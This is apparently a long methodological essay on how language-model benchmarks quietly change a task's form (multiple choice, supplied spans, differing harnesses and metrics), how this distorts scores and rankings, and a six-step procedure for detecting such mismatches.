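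Suppose the standard score is the share of entities a model finds, multiplied by the share of those it labels with the right type. Model A then finds about 80% of the entities and labels 88% of them correctly, while model B finds 65% and labels 92% correctly. If the spans are supplied, the models no longer have to find the entities, which A does better, so B takes the lead. B is better at labelling, so the substituted score is accurate for labelling but wrong for entity recognition. With four types, correcting for chance gives A 0.84 and B 0.89, and B still leads.

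The averages reverse too, and a reader who sees only the averages can't tell why.

*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models can write as if from a past period, and a multiple-choice format would have left out the writing. The researchers took answers that had scored below 0.5 and showed each one, next to the true answer, to the model that had written it. All the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers. Because they could recognise a better answer that they had failed to produce, the researchers decided against multiple choice.

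### Metrics that share a name

Two scores can both be called accuracy but measure different things. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In one task, identifying the root cause of a software vulnerability, unreadable answers are left out of the total. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right, so it scored 100%. Its score would be 0.2% if all 1,000 questions were counted. With standardised prompts, settings and answer extraction, the same model scored 70.9%.

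A metric can also suit one task and not another. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) compared general word-based metrics with ones fitted to each task, such as numerical equality for mathematics. Across 17 sets of model outputs, the choice of metric could change the ranking.

### Smaller gaps between models

Guessing pushes scores closer together. If one model knows 60% of the answers, another knows 50%, and both guess on the rest, they score 70% and 62.5% with four options, and 80% and 75% with two. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5 and then to 5, while the random error shrinks much less. On a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the three gaps are about 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2 standard errors, if the models' mistakes are independent. So a difference that is barely detectable on a free-answer test would look like noise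 on a yes-or-no test. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because it widens the gap and the error by the same factor.

Supplying part of the answer can narrow the gap further by pushing all the scores towards 100%. In the invented example, a 10-point difference became a 4-point difference in the other direction.

### Averages over unlike tests

According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU combine results with a plain mean by default. In a plain mean, a point on one test counts as much as a point on any other. If one test separates the models by 30 points and another by 3, the first largely determines the ranking.

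In 2024, the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared open models, began correcting each score for chance before averaging. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains the change with an example in which model A scores 0 on a generative test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25, although B was clearly better on the generative test and neither model did meaningfully better than guessing on the two-option test.

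The formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20. If a score below chance counts as zero, B has the higher average, 5 to 2. If the negative score stands, A does, 2 to −5. Anyone who corrects averages has to choose between these rules, because a model can easily score below chance on a small test by bad luck.

Hugging Face also points out that the correction changes the weight of each test. One raw point on a two-option test becomes two corrected points, while a point on a generative test remains one.

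Some averages contain so little of a task that its form hardly matters. Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Climate-Eval*, combined 13 datasets into 25 tasks, which their abstract describes as covering text classification, question answering and information extraction. In 24 of the 25, the model picks from a fixed set of labels or options. Three of the question-answering tasks ask whether a given response answers a given question, and the other two are multiple choice. (Their section on limitations does say that the benchmark is largely classification.)

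The exception is a named entity task on scientific abstracts, with 13 types such as greenhouse gases and climate hazards. It uses the standard form and requires an exact span and type. Nine open models averaged 0.13 on it without worked examples and 0.20 with five, and the best result was 0.30, from Mistral 24B. With five examples, the average over all 25 tasks was 0.53, and it would be 0.55 without the entity task. A team that used the overall average to choose a model for extracting climate hazards from reports would be relying almost entirely on results from other tasks.

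Sorting science news into 20 categories was also difficult, with no score above 0.34, so the low entity score doesn't prove that finding things is always harder than classifying them. The entity task also used unusual entity types and required models to write their answers as JSON, a structured data format. In the classification tasks, the program compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model couldn't give an invalid answer.

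A single correction for chance also could not fix the Climate-Eval average, because the average combines accuracy, entity-level F1 and macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each label). On a balanced two-label test, always giving the same answer yields an accuracy of 0.50 but a macro-F1 of 0.33.

The mix of questions affects scores and rankings even when all the questions have the same form. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the share of each subject in a benchmark. A model's accuracy moved by 3.4 points on average in English and 5.0 in Korean, and some pairs of models switched order in the ranking.

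### When the order of models survives

A substituted form ranks a set of models in the same order as the standard form if its score rises whenever the standard score rises. Blind guessing preserves the order because k + (1 − k)c always increases with k. Leaving out part of a task preserves it if the models that are better at the omitted part are also better at the rest. That is plausible for small and large versions of the same model, but less so for models with different training. Whether the order is preserved depends on the models compared as well as the test, so adding one unusual model can make the two rankings differ.

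A mismatch can change the order of the averages even when it leaves the order on each test the same. Suppose model A knows 70% of the answers on one test and model B knows 60%, and they score 80% and 88% on a second, generative test. A leads on average, 75 to 74. If the first test offers four options and the models guess at random when they don't know the answer, A scores 77.5 on it and B scores 70. A is still ahead on that test, but B now leads on average, 79 to 78.75. Correcting for chance restores the right order here, because guessing was the only thing that changed.

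*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers some evidence that scores on a substituted form of a task can track scores on the standard form. The researchers turned open questions about images into multiple-choice questions and used a language model's grades for the open answers as the reference. Multiple-choice scores correlated with those grades at 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97 on three datasets. When a simple rule graded the open answers instead, the correlations were 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00. A substituted form can therefore be a better guide than the standard form scored by a crude rule, though a correlation of 0.71 leaves plenty of room for models to change places in a ranking.

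Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, found much less stability. Twelve open models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings, all in ordinary use. The settings differed in the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the program read a generated answer or compared the probabilities of the options. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%, or roughly 0.07 to 0.85 after correction for chance. Compared with the reference setting, a typical setting reversed the ranking of about 29% of model pairs.

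Four models came first under at least one setting, but two of these results are weak because the winners led by only one question and three questions. One of these narrow winners, mixtral-8x7b, rose from eleventh of twelve in the reference setting, where models generated a letter, to first when the program compared probabilities. The same change moved gemma4-31b from first to ninth or tenth.

Some of this instability occurs even when the task stays the same. When the models generated their answers, gemma4-31b won every time with two of the lettered prompts, and qwen3-14b won every time when the options were numbered instead. Choosing "2" is the same task as choosing "B", so a changed ranking alone doesn't show that the task has changed.

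### What the reader compares

A comparison of models on one benchmark only needs to rank them correctly, but even the ranking can be wrong. On RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, the order of two models depended on the scoring method. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% and Qwen3.6 85.9% when a program searched their generated answers for a letter, but Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 59.2% when the program compared the probabilities of the options. Chandak and colleagues found milder ranking changes when they removed the options.

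Even when the substituted form of a task ranks language models correctly, it can mislead when a language model is compared with an older specialised system, because published results for the older system are usually in the standard form and so lie on a different scale. For example, a language model that scored 90 on klej-ner would seem to beat HerBERT-large by two points if someone compared it with HerBERT's entity-level F1 of 87.79, but it would be six points behind HerBERT's accuracy on the same test. The overestimate of around 5% in relation extraction arose in much the same way.

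A third comparison is between benchmarks that share a task name. In two of the cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, models rate the severity of vulnerabilities and identify the group behind an attack. Berriche and colleagues measured how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the ten models, using Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ-b was 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers.

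They attribute the disagreement between CTI-Bench and AthenaBench largely to scoring. For severity, CTI-Bench reports an average error, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, where higher is better. For attacker attribution, one of CTI-Bench's scores gives credit for naming a related group or using another name for the same group, while AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. A good result for "attacker attribution" on one benchmark is weak evidence of how the model will do on the other.

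The same dataset can be used to test different tasks. Kurfalı and colleagues note that the evaluation of ClimateGPT, a climate-specialised model, turned a three-way test of whether evidence supports a claim into a two-way one. With balanced labels, that change alone raises the accuracy expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%.

### Three versions of MMLU

In the best-known case of one benchmark name covering several tasks, users noticed in 2023 that the LLaMA models scored much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software used to run MMLU. Three programs were in use, all with the same questions and the same five worked examples.

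The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable one as the answer. HELM, an evaluation harness from Stanford, took the most probable next word. If that word was "Zygote", the model got no credit, even if the right letter was more probable than the other three. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together. Hugging Face ran all three on eight models, five of which appear here.

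| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-65b | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| llama-30b | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| falcon-40b | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| llama-7b | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| gpt-neox-20b | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The EleutherAI harness ranked falcon-40b first, while the other two programs ranked it third. The harness also halved the gap between the best and worst of the eight models, from 38 points to 19. The strongest models lost the most, while gpt-neox-20b, which did no better than guessing when scored on letters, gained seven points. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain all of these differences.

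EleutherAI soon changed its harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face reran the models. HELM later extended its test from 5 of MMLU's subjects to all 57, and published every prompt and response. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, also had models write the letter of their answer, partly because some companies no longer gave access to probabilities. Their scores still differed from the developers' by up to 5 points. Claude 2.1 got 73.5%, while its developer reported 78.5%.

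Other faults took longer to find. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Open LLM Leaderboard had ignored everything in a response after the first colon, which left some capable models with a score of 0. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts that in February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its program had rejected correct answers to mathematics problems because of their formatting. The average score on those problems rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, a month before the leaderboard closed.

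Evaluation libraries still use different prompts, but the differences seem to matter less for recent reasoning models on simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares four libraries that each word the GPQA-Diamond prompt differently. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings on one model and got scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance.

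The surrounding software has a larger effect on scores for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same programming benchmark, 45.9% and 55.4%, obtained with different software running the agent. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for recording such settings with each result, because the main evaluation harnesses store results in incompatible formats.

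### Formats that make models look worse

Substituting another form of a task usually raises models' scores, but an awkward output format lowers them. Zhan and colleagues, for example, had models write the character positions of each name. When they rescored those answers on CoNLL-2003 by name and type alone, the average F1 rose from 61.6 to 92.4. In the two models they examined more closely, at least 81% of the wrong positions were off by no more than three characters.

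Requiring even a common output format can lower a model's score. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer three reasoning tests in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and compared the results with free-form answers. All six open models scored lower on average when asked for a format. Most of the loss came from the request alone, before any software forced the model to follow the format. Models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second step, so most of it was not due to missing knowledge.

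The three most recent of the four closed models scored no lower on average when the prompt only asked for a format. A required format can therefore put open models at a disadvantage. With free answers, the open model OLMo 3.1 32B averaged 72.7% and the closed model GPT-5.4 nano averaged 70.8%. When the prompt asked for one of the four formats, OLMo's average fell to 71.8% and GPT-5.4 nano's rose to 73.3%.

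## Why benchmarks change the task, and when the change is defensible

Designers usually change a task for practical reasons, and rarely to mislead anyone. Their software handles some task formats more easily than others, somebody else built their data, and the answers are expensive to grade. The task usually keeps its old name because nobody has a reason to replace it. Evalita-LLM, the Italian benchmark by Magnini and colleagues, is a useful case because its designers faced these pressures and tried to resist some of them.

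"Evalita-LLM: Benchmarking Large Language Models on Italian" objects to recasting every task as multiple choice, which it says often produces "artificial formulations", such as named entity recognition in which the model picks an entity type for each token. Its benchmark has six multiple-choice tasks and four generation tasks. Most of the data comes from Evalita, a series of Italian shared tasks that has produced about 70 datasets.

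| Task | What systems originally did | What the model does in Evalita-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Word in context | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | The same |
| Textual entailment | Decide whether one text follows from another | The same |
| Sentiment analysis | Sort tweets into four classes | The same |
| Hate speech | Decide whether a text is hateful | The same |
| Admission tests | Choose one of five answers in a medical exam | The same |
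| FAQ | Find the right entry among 406 | Choose one of four answers |
| Lexical substitution | Suggest synonyms that fit a sentence | The same |
| Entity recognition | Mark names and their types | List names and their types |
| Relation extraction | Link test results to medical tests, with character positions | List linked phrases from one sentence, without positions |
| Summarisation | Write a summary | The same |

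Six of the ten tasks are multiple-choice, but that format changed only one of them, the FAQ task. The other five always consisted of picking a label or an option.

One task in Evalita-LLM comes from a 2016 competition that used the help pages of a water company. Systems had to match customer queries from the company's logs to the right entry among 406 frequently asked questions, and the best system scored 44.39. Evalita-LLM instead gives the model a question and four answers to choose from. One item asks what type of use applies to business premises that are temporarily empty. Only the right answer mentions a type of use, while the others explain low water pressure in the high parts of towns, how to take over a contract, and how to request a sewer connection.

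The new version has 406 items, exactly as many as there were entries, so its questions are probably the company's own rather than the customers'. If so, the model no longer has to deal with customers' wording either. A random guess would find a particular entry about 0.25% of the time in the original, but it finds the right answer 25% of the time in the new version. The model that Magnini and colleagues call LLM-5 scored 98.00. They say openly that they derived a new task from the old one, but their overview lists it under question answering. A reader who compared 98.00 with 44.39 would be comparing two different tasks.

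### Where the pressure comes from

Evalita-LLM runs on EleutherAI's harness, which supports both multiple choice and generation, but multiple choice is less work for the designer. The designer supplies the options and the harness picks the most probable one. For generation, the designer also needs an output format, a script to extract the answers, and a rule for when to stop generation, because a model may answer correctly and then keep writing.

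The output format caused the most trouble. In the entity task, models had to write each name and its type with a dollar sign in between. Six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had average F1 scores between 14 and 40, while a fine-tuned BERT had scored 89 in the original competition. Magnini and colleagues say that a format can work fairly well for one model and very badly for another, regardless of how well either recognises people and organisations.

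When multiple-choice options are full answers, long ones tend to lose because the harness adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which are negative. An answer of 5 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each gets −3.5, while an answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each gets −4.5, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing by length only partly corrects this. On the FAQ task, LLM-5 scored 98.00 when it chose a letter, 28.93 when the harness compared full answers, and 39.90 when the comparison was adjusted for length.

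Generation also takes more computing time, so Magnini and colleagues used fewer prompts for it. A full run still took between 14 and 29 hours per model on one graphics processor. They kept a candidate task only if it ran in reasonable time and wasn't too hard for the six models. About half of their 15 or so candidates suited generation, but only four of the final ten use it. The numbers are small, but this kind of selection could unintentionally favour easier task formats.

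In *GUIDEBENCH*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2025) test whether models follow rules written for a particular business, and summarisation is one of their seven categories. They find open-ended tasks "challenging to directly evaluate", so the model chooses among ready-made responses instead of writing its own, and is scored on accuracy. This is a reasonable test of rule-following, since a model has to understand the rules to see which response obeys them.

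The category name "summarisation" may have affected how Diao and colleagues interpreted three small models' scores of 0%, 3% and 21%. They suggest that such models struggle to compress content and keep to an output format at the same time, but the task didn't require compression. A score of 0% is worse than guessing, so the format is the more likely cause.

Designers also reuse existing data, as Magnini and colleagues did to avoid annotating new datasets. Subramonian and colleagues give the older example of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar, which later researchers turned into a benchmark although its creators hadn't meant it for evaluating models. Reuse can also keep a task in the form an earlier dataset gave it. Anyone who starts from klej-ner, for example, has only the sentence labels and not the entity spans they were based on.

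A prompt can also keep the name of a task it no longer tests. According to Magnini and colleagues, designers often copy prompts from one dataset to another without checking how they work. Half of the templates in Evalita-LLM begin with a sentence that describes the task, such as the Italian for "You have to carry out a sentiment analysis task." That description is accurate, but a label like this can stay in place when the rest of the prompt changes, as it did in the finance prompt headed "QA", where the model only judges whether a supplied answer is valid. Adding the opening sentence can also change scores substantially. It raised one model's FAQ score from 31.92 to 57.36 and lowered another's entity score from 48.31 to 28.20.

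Finally, a suite that aims for wide coverage needs headings that readers recognise. Evalita-LLM has two tests under the heading of question answering, the FAQ task and the medical exam, but neither requires a model to compose an answer.

### What practitioners think of the definitions

Tasks might also change form because researchers don't agree on what they are. The survey by Subramonian and colleagues offers some evidence on this. It asked 46 participants about eight tasks: sentiment analysis, question answering, summarisation, translation, named entity recognition, natural language inference (also called textual entailment), coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) and dependency parsing (analysing the grammar of a sentence). For each task they knew, participants rated from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines it, how well the usual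 formats capture the skill behind it, and how good its datasets and metrics are.

Participants rated coreference resolution and translation as better defined than natural language inference and sentiment analysis, which both got ratings from 2 to 6. Tasks with clearer definitions tended to get better marks for their benchmarks, but the link was weak, especially for metrics. Participants thought that translation and summarisation were fairly well defined but had poor metrics. This fits the reason Diao and colleagues gave for their change. A designer who replaces writing a summary with choosing one may know well what summarisation is but distrust the ways of scoring it.

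The survey can't support much more than that. Subramonian and colleagues recruited the 46 participants through Twitter, Slack groups, mailing lists and one technology company, and 32 of them were academic researchers. Few participants gave any rating below 4, so there is little room for differences, and a comparison across tasks has only eight data points. Subramonian and colleagues also warn that participants' opinions of a task's definition may have influenced their opinions of its benchmarks.

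A high clarity rating doesn't prove agreement either, because participants didn't write down their own definitions. Two people could both rate question answering a 6 while one is thinking of free-form answers and the other of multiple choice.

### The case for changing the form

Some standard task formats were shaped by older systems. Tagging every token, for instance, is better suited to encoders than to generative models. A designer testing whether a model can recognise organisations has good reason to use a format the model can handle.

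Many uses also need less than the standard form provides. Someone who sorts news stories by whether they mention a company needs only one label per story. Entity-level F1 would penalise boundary errors that don't matter for this use.

The most ambitious defence is that a test that is easier to run is good enough if it ranks models in the same order as the original. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. In that study, 15 models responded to users' instructions, and GPT-4o compared each response with one from a baseline model. The same 15 models then judged pairs of responses and were scored on how well their choices agreed with GPT-4o's. The models' rankings as writers and as judges correlated at 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult and mostly technical instructions, and at 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose instructions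 are more open-ended.

In one benchmark, models only judge which of two responses is better. The preferred response in each pair is already known, so testing a new model requires no new grading. Combined with IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can score, the benchmark ranked 23 models much as human voters do on the website ChatBot Arena, with a correlation of 0.94.

### Why the defence doesn't cover the name

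These arguments can justify running a substituted test, but not reporting it under the old name. If token tags don't suit generative models, a designer can ask for inline markers or a list, and the model still has to find the names. A user who needs document labels should look for a document-labelling benchmark, and calling that benchmark named entity recognition makes it harder to find. The data should also resemble the user's documents. News stories often mention people, places and companies together, but no sentence in klej-ner contains more than one type of entity.

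The ranking argument needs evidence about the models and task in question, and the evidence from Liu and colleagues has limitations. They discarded every pair on which GPT-4o changed its preference when the order of the two responses was swapped. This removed 51% of the items on Arena-Hard and 58% on AlpacaEval, and the correlations were significantly lower without it. GPT-4o also provided the standard for both writing and judging, so its preferences may have strengthened the correlation between the two, although the agreement with human voters makes it unlikely that they explain all of it.

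Lin and colleagues found that models' ability to answer questions matched their ability to judge answers much more closely when the judges used their own answers as a reference. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when the answer options were removed from multiple-choice questions.

Even a high correlation may be weak evidence that two tests measure the same task. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Among benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, those meant to measure the same capability often correlated no more strongly than those meant to measure different ones. A generally stronger model tends to do better on all of them, so a mathematics test might rank models much as a summarisation test does. Researchers who substitute another form of a task should therefore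 check that it correlates with the standard form more strongly than an unrelated test does.

Desai and colleagues also found cases in which benchmarks that shared a task structure or score format correlated more strongly with each other than benchmarks of the same concept did. This is especially worrying for substituted forms, which keep the concept but change the format.

### Conditions for a defensible change

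Changing a task's form is defensible if the designer states the change where the score appears and can name a use that the new form suits. If someone treats the score as evidence about the standard task, the designer also needs to have measured how scores on the two forms relate. A test presented only as "sentence-level entity classification" doesn't need that comparison.

*EvalBuilder* (2026), which assesses benchmarks built by language models, measures how well a substitute benchmark reproduces the reference benchmark's ranking of models. It takes every pair of models that the reference puts in a definite order and calculates the share that the substitute puts in the same order, counting a tie on the substitute as an error. Six models form 15 pairs, so if two neighbours trade places, the result is 14/15, or 93%. *EvalBuilder* also checks whether the agreement extends to held-out models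 and whether the substitute keeps the scale of the reference scores and the distances between them. To calculate the uncertainty, Desai and colleagues resample whole families of models rather than single models, since several sizes of one model don't provide independent evidence.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, come close to meeting all the conditions. In February 2026 they asked six chatbots 2,100 five-option questions about same-day BBC news in six languages. They report in the abstract that the best systems scored over 90%, and immediately add that these are multiple-choice scores.

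Questions from one later day were asked both with and without answer options to measure the options' effect. Over 850 paired answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Correcting for blind guessing would lower 86.9% only to 83.6%, so most of the drop must have another cause, such as losing the chance to eliminate wrong options or recognise the right one.

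The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without answer options, whichever model graded the answers. That supports using the multiple-choice ranking for these chatbots, but most of them were easy to tell apart, with scores from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main test. The support is weaker for the order of the top two, which were less than a point apart. The gaps between scores also changed, since GPT-4o mini lost 22 points without the options while Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 (on a smaller set of questions).

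The study is weakest as a measure of how accurate chatbots are in real use. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't give it five answers to choose from, and Suzgun and colleagues say that this accuracy is probably closer to the free-response figures, or lower. They used multiple choice for the main results because they could score it more precisely.

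## How to detect a mismatch

A reader can look for an undeclared change of form in six steps. The first three need only a sample of items and the source papers, and are often enough to show that a mismatch exists. The last three involve running programs and models, and help show how much the mismatch matters.

### Step 1: write down the task form

The first step is to read about 20 raw items from the evaluation harness, along with the scoring code, and record each item's input, permitted outputs, correctness rule and metric. The dataset alone isn't enough, because different harnesses can turn the same items into different tasks, as they did with MMLU.

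Zhou and Shbita print an item from the instruction-following test IFEval that shows why the scoring code matters. The prompt requests a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". The scoring program only counts the i's, so a model could pass by returning a single letter instead of a story.

If a language model judges the outputs, the scoring rule includes the judge's prompt and version. On ComplexBench, another instruction-following test, Zhou and Shbita found that the same judge's scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2% depending on the random seed.

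A combined score can also hide an improvement on one criterion. In a second experiment, Zhou and Shbita had models turn written descriptions into sequence diagrams, and two judge models scored the diagrams on several criteria, such as syntax, logic and completeness. Changes to the prompt raised the logic score of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.71 to 80.58 and that of Granite 3.3 8B from 58.90 to 73.90, but the combined score, which weights the criteria equally, went down.

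Reading the items doesn't reveal how the gold answers were chosen. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a six-language dataset in which annotators marked spans. When they disagreed, the software settled ties by position, and nobody reviewed the disputed cases. The gold answers matched annotator A's spans more often than annotator B's in every language, by 2.7 to 12.9 points. A system that draws boundaries the way A does therefore has an advantage, although neither annotator was more correct.

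### Step 2: compare the form with the source papers

There are usually two papers to check, the one that introduced the dataset and the one that set the standard definition of the task. For klej-ner, these are the KLEJ paper and the CoNLL-2003 shared task paper. The items match the KLEJ paper but not the shared task, so the error is in the leaderboard's label. If a dataset's items match neither paper, somebody probably changed their form later, perhaps when adding the dataset to a harness.

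Comparing the four parts separately helps because a benchmark can keep the standard input and outputs but use a looser correctness rule. This comparison checks content validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a task represents all the important aspects of what it measures.

This step works well for old tasks with settled definitions and poorly for vaguer abilities, because a reader can't establish a mismatch with a definition that nobody has written down. Desai and colleagues noted what each of their 56 benchmarks was meant to measure, using short phrases from the original papers. One paper's phrase was "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's was "content safety dataset", and the researchers had to decide that both meant detecting unsafe content.

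### Step 3: name the task with the label hidden

Anyone who has seen the heading "summarisation" will be inclined to see summarisation in the items. A reviewer can avoid this by covering the heading, reading the items and the scoring rule, and writing down what the model has to do. A second person who doesn't know the benchmark can then do the same. If both describe psc as something like "decide whether two summaries are about the same article", the label is probably wrong. If their answers differ, the items may mix several tasks.

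Reading a benchmark's items without its label can reveal a mismatch. One item in BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, reads "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct. Without the label, many people would say this item tests reading comprehension or reasoning. Desai and colleagues point out that a biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often publish BBQ's accuracy score as their only bias result for a new model.

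Anyone checking for a mismatch needs to see the scoring rule, because some tasks can't be identified from their items alone. In DecodingTrust-Fair, the model gets a list of a person's attributes, including race and gender, and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The items look like income prediction, and only the metric, which compares predictions across groups, shows that the test is about fairness.

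Two people from the same field may name tasks the same way, so an outsider is often a better second reader. Both readers will also tend to describe how a person would solve the item, but a model may solve it differently.

### Step 4: run baselines that can't do the task

One way to detect a mismatch is to test a baseline that can't perform the named task, either a program or a model with part of its input removed. If the baseline scores well, a model without the named ability could too.

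The simplest baseline gives the same answer every time. On a test with labels, that answer should be the most common label. In March 2026, Zhou and Shbita reported that a program that always returns the same string, such as "AAA", scored 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had scored 19.72 on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The fixed string mainly passed formatting constraints, such as length and letter frequency, not constraints that depend on content.

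The constant answer's score of 17.55 is effectively the bottom of the scale. Correcting for chance with that score as the baseline reduces GPT-2's 19.72 to 2.6, so there is little evidence that GPT-2 could follow instructions at all. The same correction would reduce a score of 80 only to 75.7. The constant answer therefore doesn't discredit high scores on IFEval, but the story item from step 1 limits what they mean, because a strong model can get full credit on it for a story that isn't told by a man.

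Another kind of baseline removes part of the input. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) lists several that researchers have used, including passages without their questions and questions without their images. For multiple choice, the equivalent baseline shows only the options, which was enough to score 93% on GoldenSwag. For summary-pair verification, a designer can hide the text. If a model can still tell the true summaries from the false ones, it is using cues in their wording.

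If a strong model scores high without the passage, the questions may contain clues, or the model may have learned the answers in training. Either way the items don't test reading, but only the clues are a fault in the wording.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains why a low score from a model that sees only part of the input is harder to interpret. Suppose each text and each summary in a verification test mentions either Monday or Tuesday, all four combinations are equally common, and a pair is a match exactly when the days agree. A model that sees only the texts, or only the summaries, scores 50%. A program that compares the two days and ignores everything else scores 100%.

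Feng and colleagues found real patterns of this kind in SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They gave a model the second sentence and some trivial patterns from the first, and it solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had considered hard. Word overlap also uses both texts, so it needs a separate test.

A test's format can be wrong for the named task even if every baseline fails the test. If someone balanced the labels in klej-ner and removed every shortcut, the model still wouldn't have to find a name.

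### Step 5: run both forms and compare the rankings

The most direct test is to run several models on the same items in both the standard and the substituted form, then compare the rankings. This requires building the standard form first, which may mean new annotation. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "benchmark agreement testing" for the general method of comparing a new benchmark with an established one.

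Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. The usual version is Spearman's ρ, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Standard form | Rank | Substituted form | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
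| A | 0.72 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.66 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.61 | 3 | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.55 | 4 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.40 | 5 | 0.79 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Kendall's τ, the other common measure, compares the order of each pair of models on the two forms. Five models form ten pairs. Eight are in the same order on both forms and two are not, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. *Signal and Noise* (2025) prefers the share of pairs in the same order, here 80%, because it is easier to interpret. All three figures describe the same result, so a report should name the measure it uses.

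With only five models, a ρ of 0.80 is weak evidence. If the two forms had nothing in common and all 120 possible orders of the models were equally likely, ρ would still be 0.80 or more in 8 of them, or about 7% of the time. One unusual model can also change ρ greatly. If E had come first on the substituted form and the others had kept their order, ρ would be −0.20.

Desai and colleagues found an example of this problem when they compared their model rankings with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. The average rank correlation (ρ) was 0.25 on the four benchmarks where models write free answers and a program checks for an exact match, and 0.74 on the other ten. They attribute the low agreement to output formatting, because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs didn't. That is plausible, but only three models were in both datasets. With three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5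 or −1, so swapping two adjacent models in otherwise identical rankings lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

Comparing model rankings is more informative with more models, but the result still depends on the choice of items. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes at a company, compared how 12 models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on real changes. The correlation was 0.92, but it fell to 0.73 without the two changes at US banks.

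A stricter correctness rule alone can change how models rank. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified and strengthened the tests that decide whether a solution works. Across 30 agents, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.79.

To interpret such a figure, a designer needs to know how consistently the standard form ranks models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares the ranking on a full test with the ranking on a random subset, and treats the result as a ceiling for agreement at that sample size. If two halves of the standard form correlate at only 0.80, a correlation of 0.80 between the two forms is not evidence of a mismatch. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, an analysis of more than 40 benchmarks, warns that such comparisons have no standard procedure and that easily overlooked choices can significantly change the result.

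A low correlation between the two forms doesn't show which one is flawed, because an awkward output format can distort the ranking of models on the standard form too. A high correlation may only mean that some models are better at nearly everything.

### Step 6: check what else the score moves with

The last step is to compare the test with other tests. Convergent validity means a score correlates with scores on other tests of the same ability. Discriminant validity means the score correlates less with scores on tests of other abilities, even when those tests have the same format.

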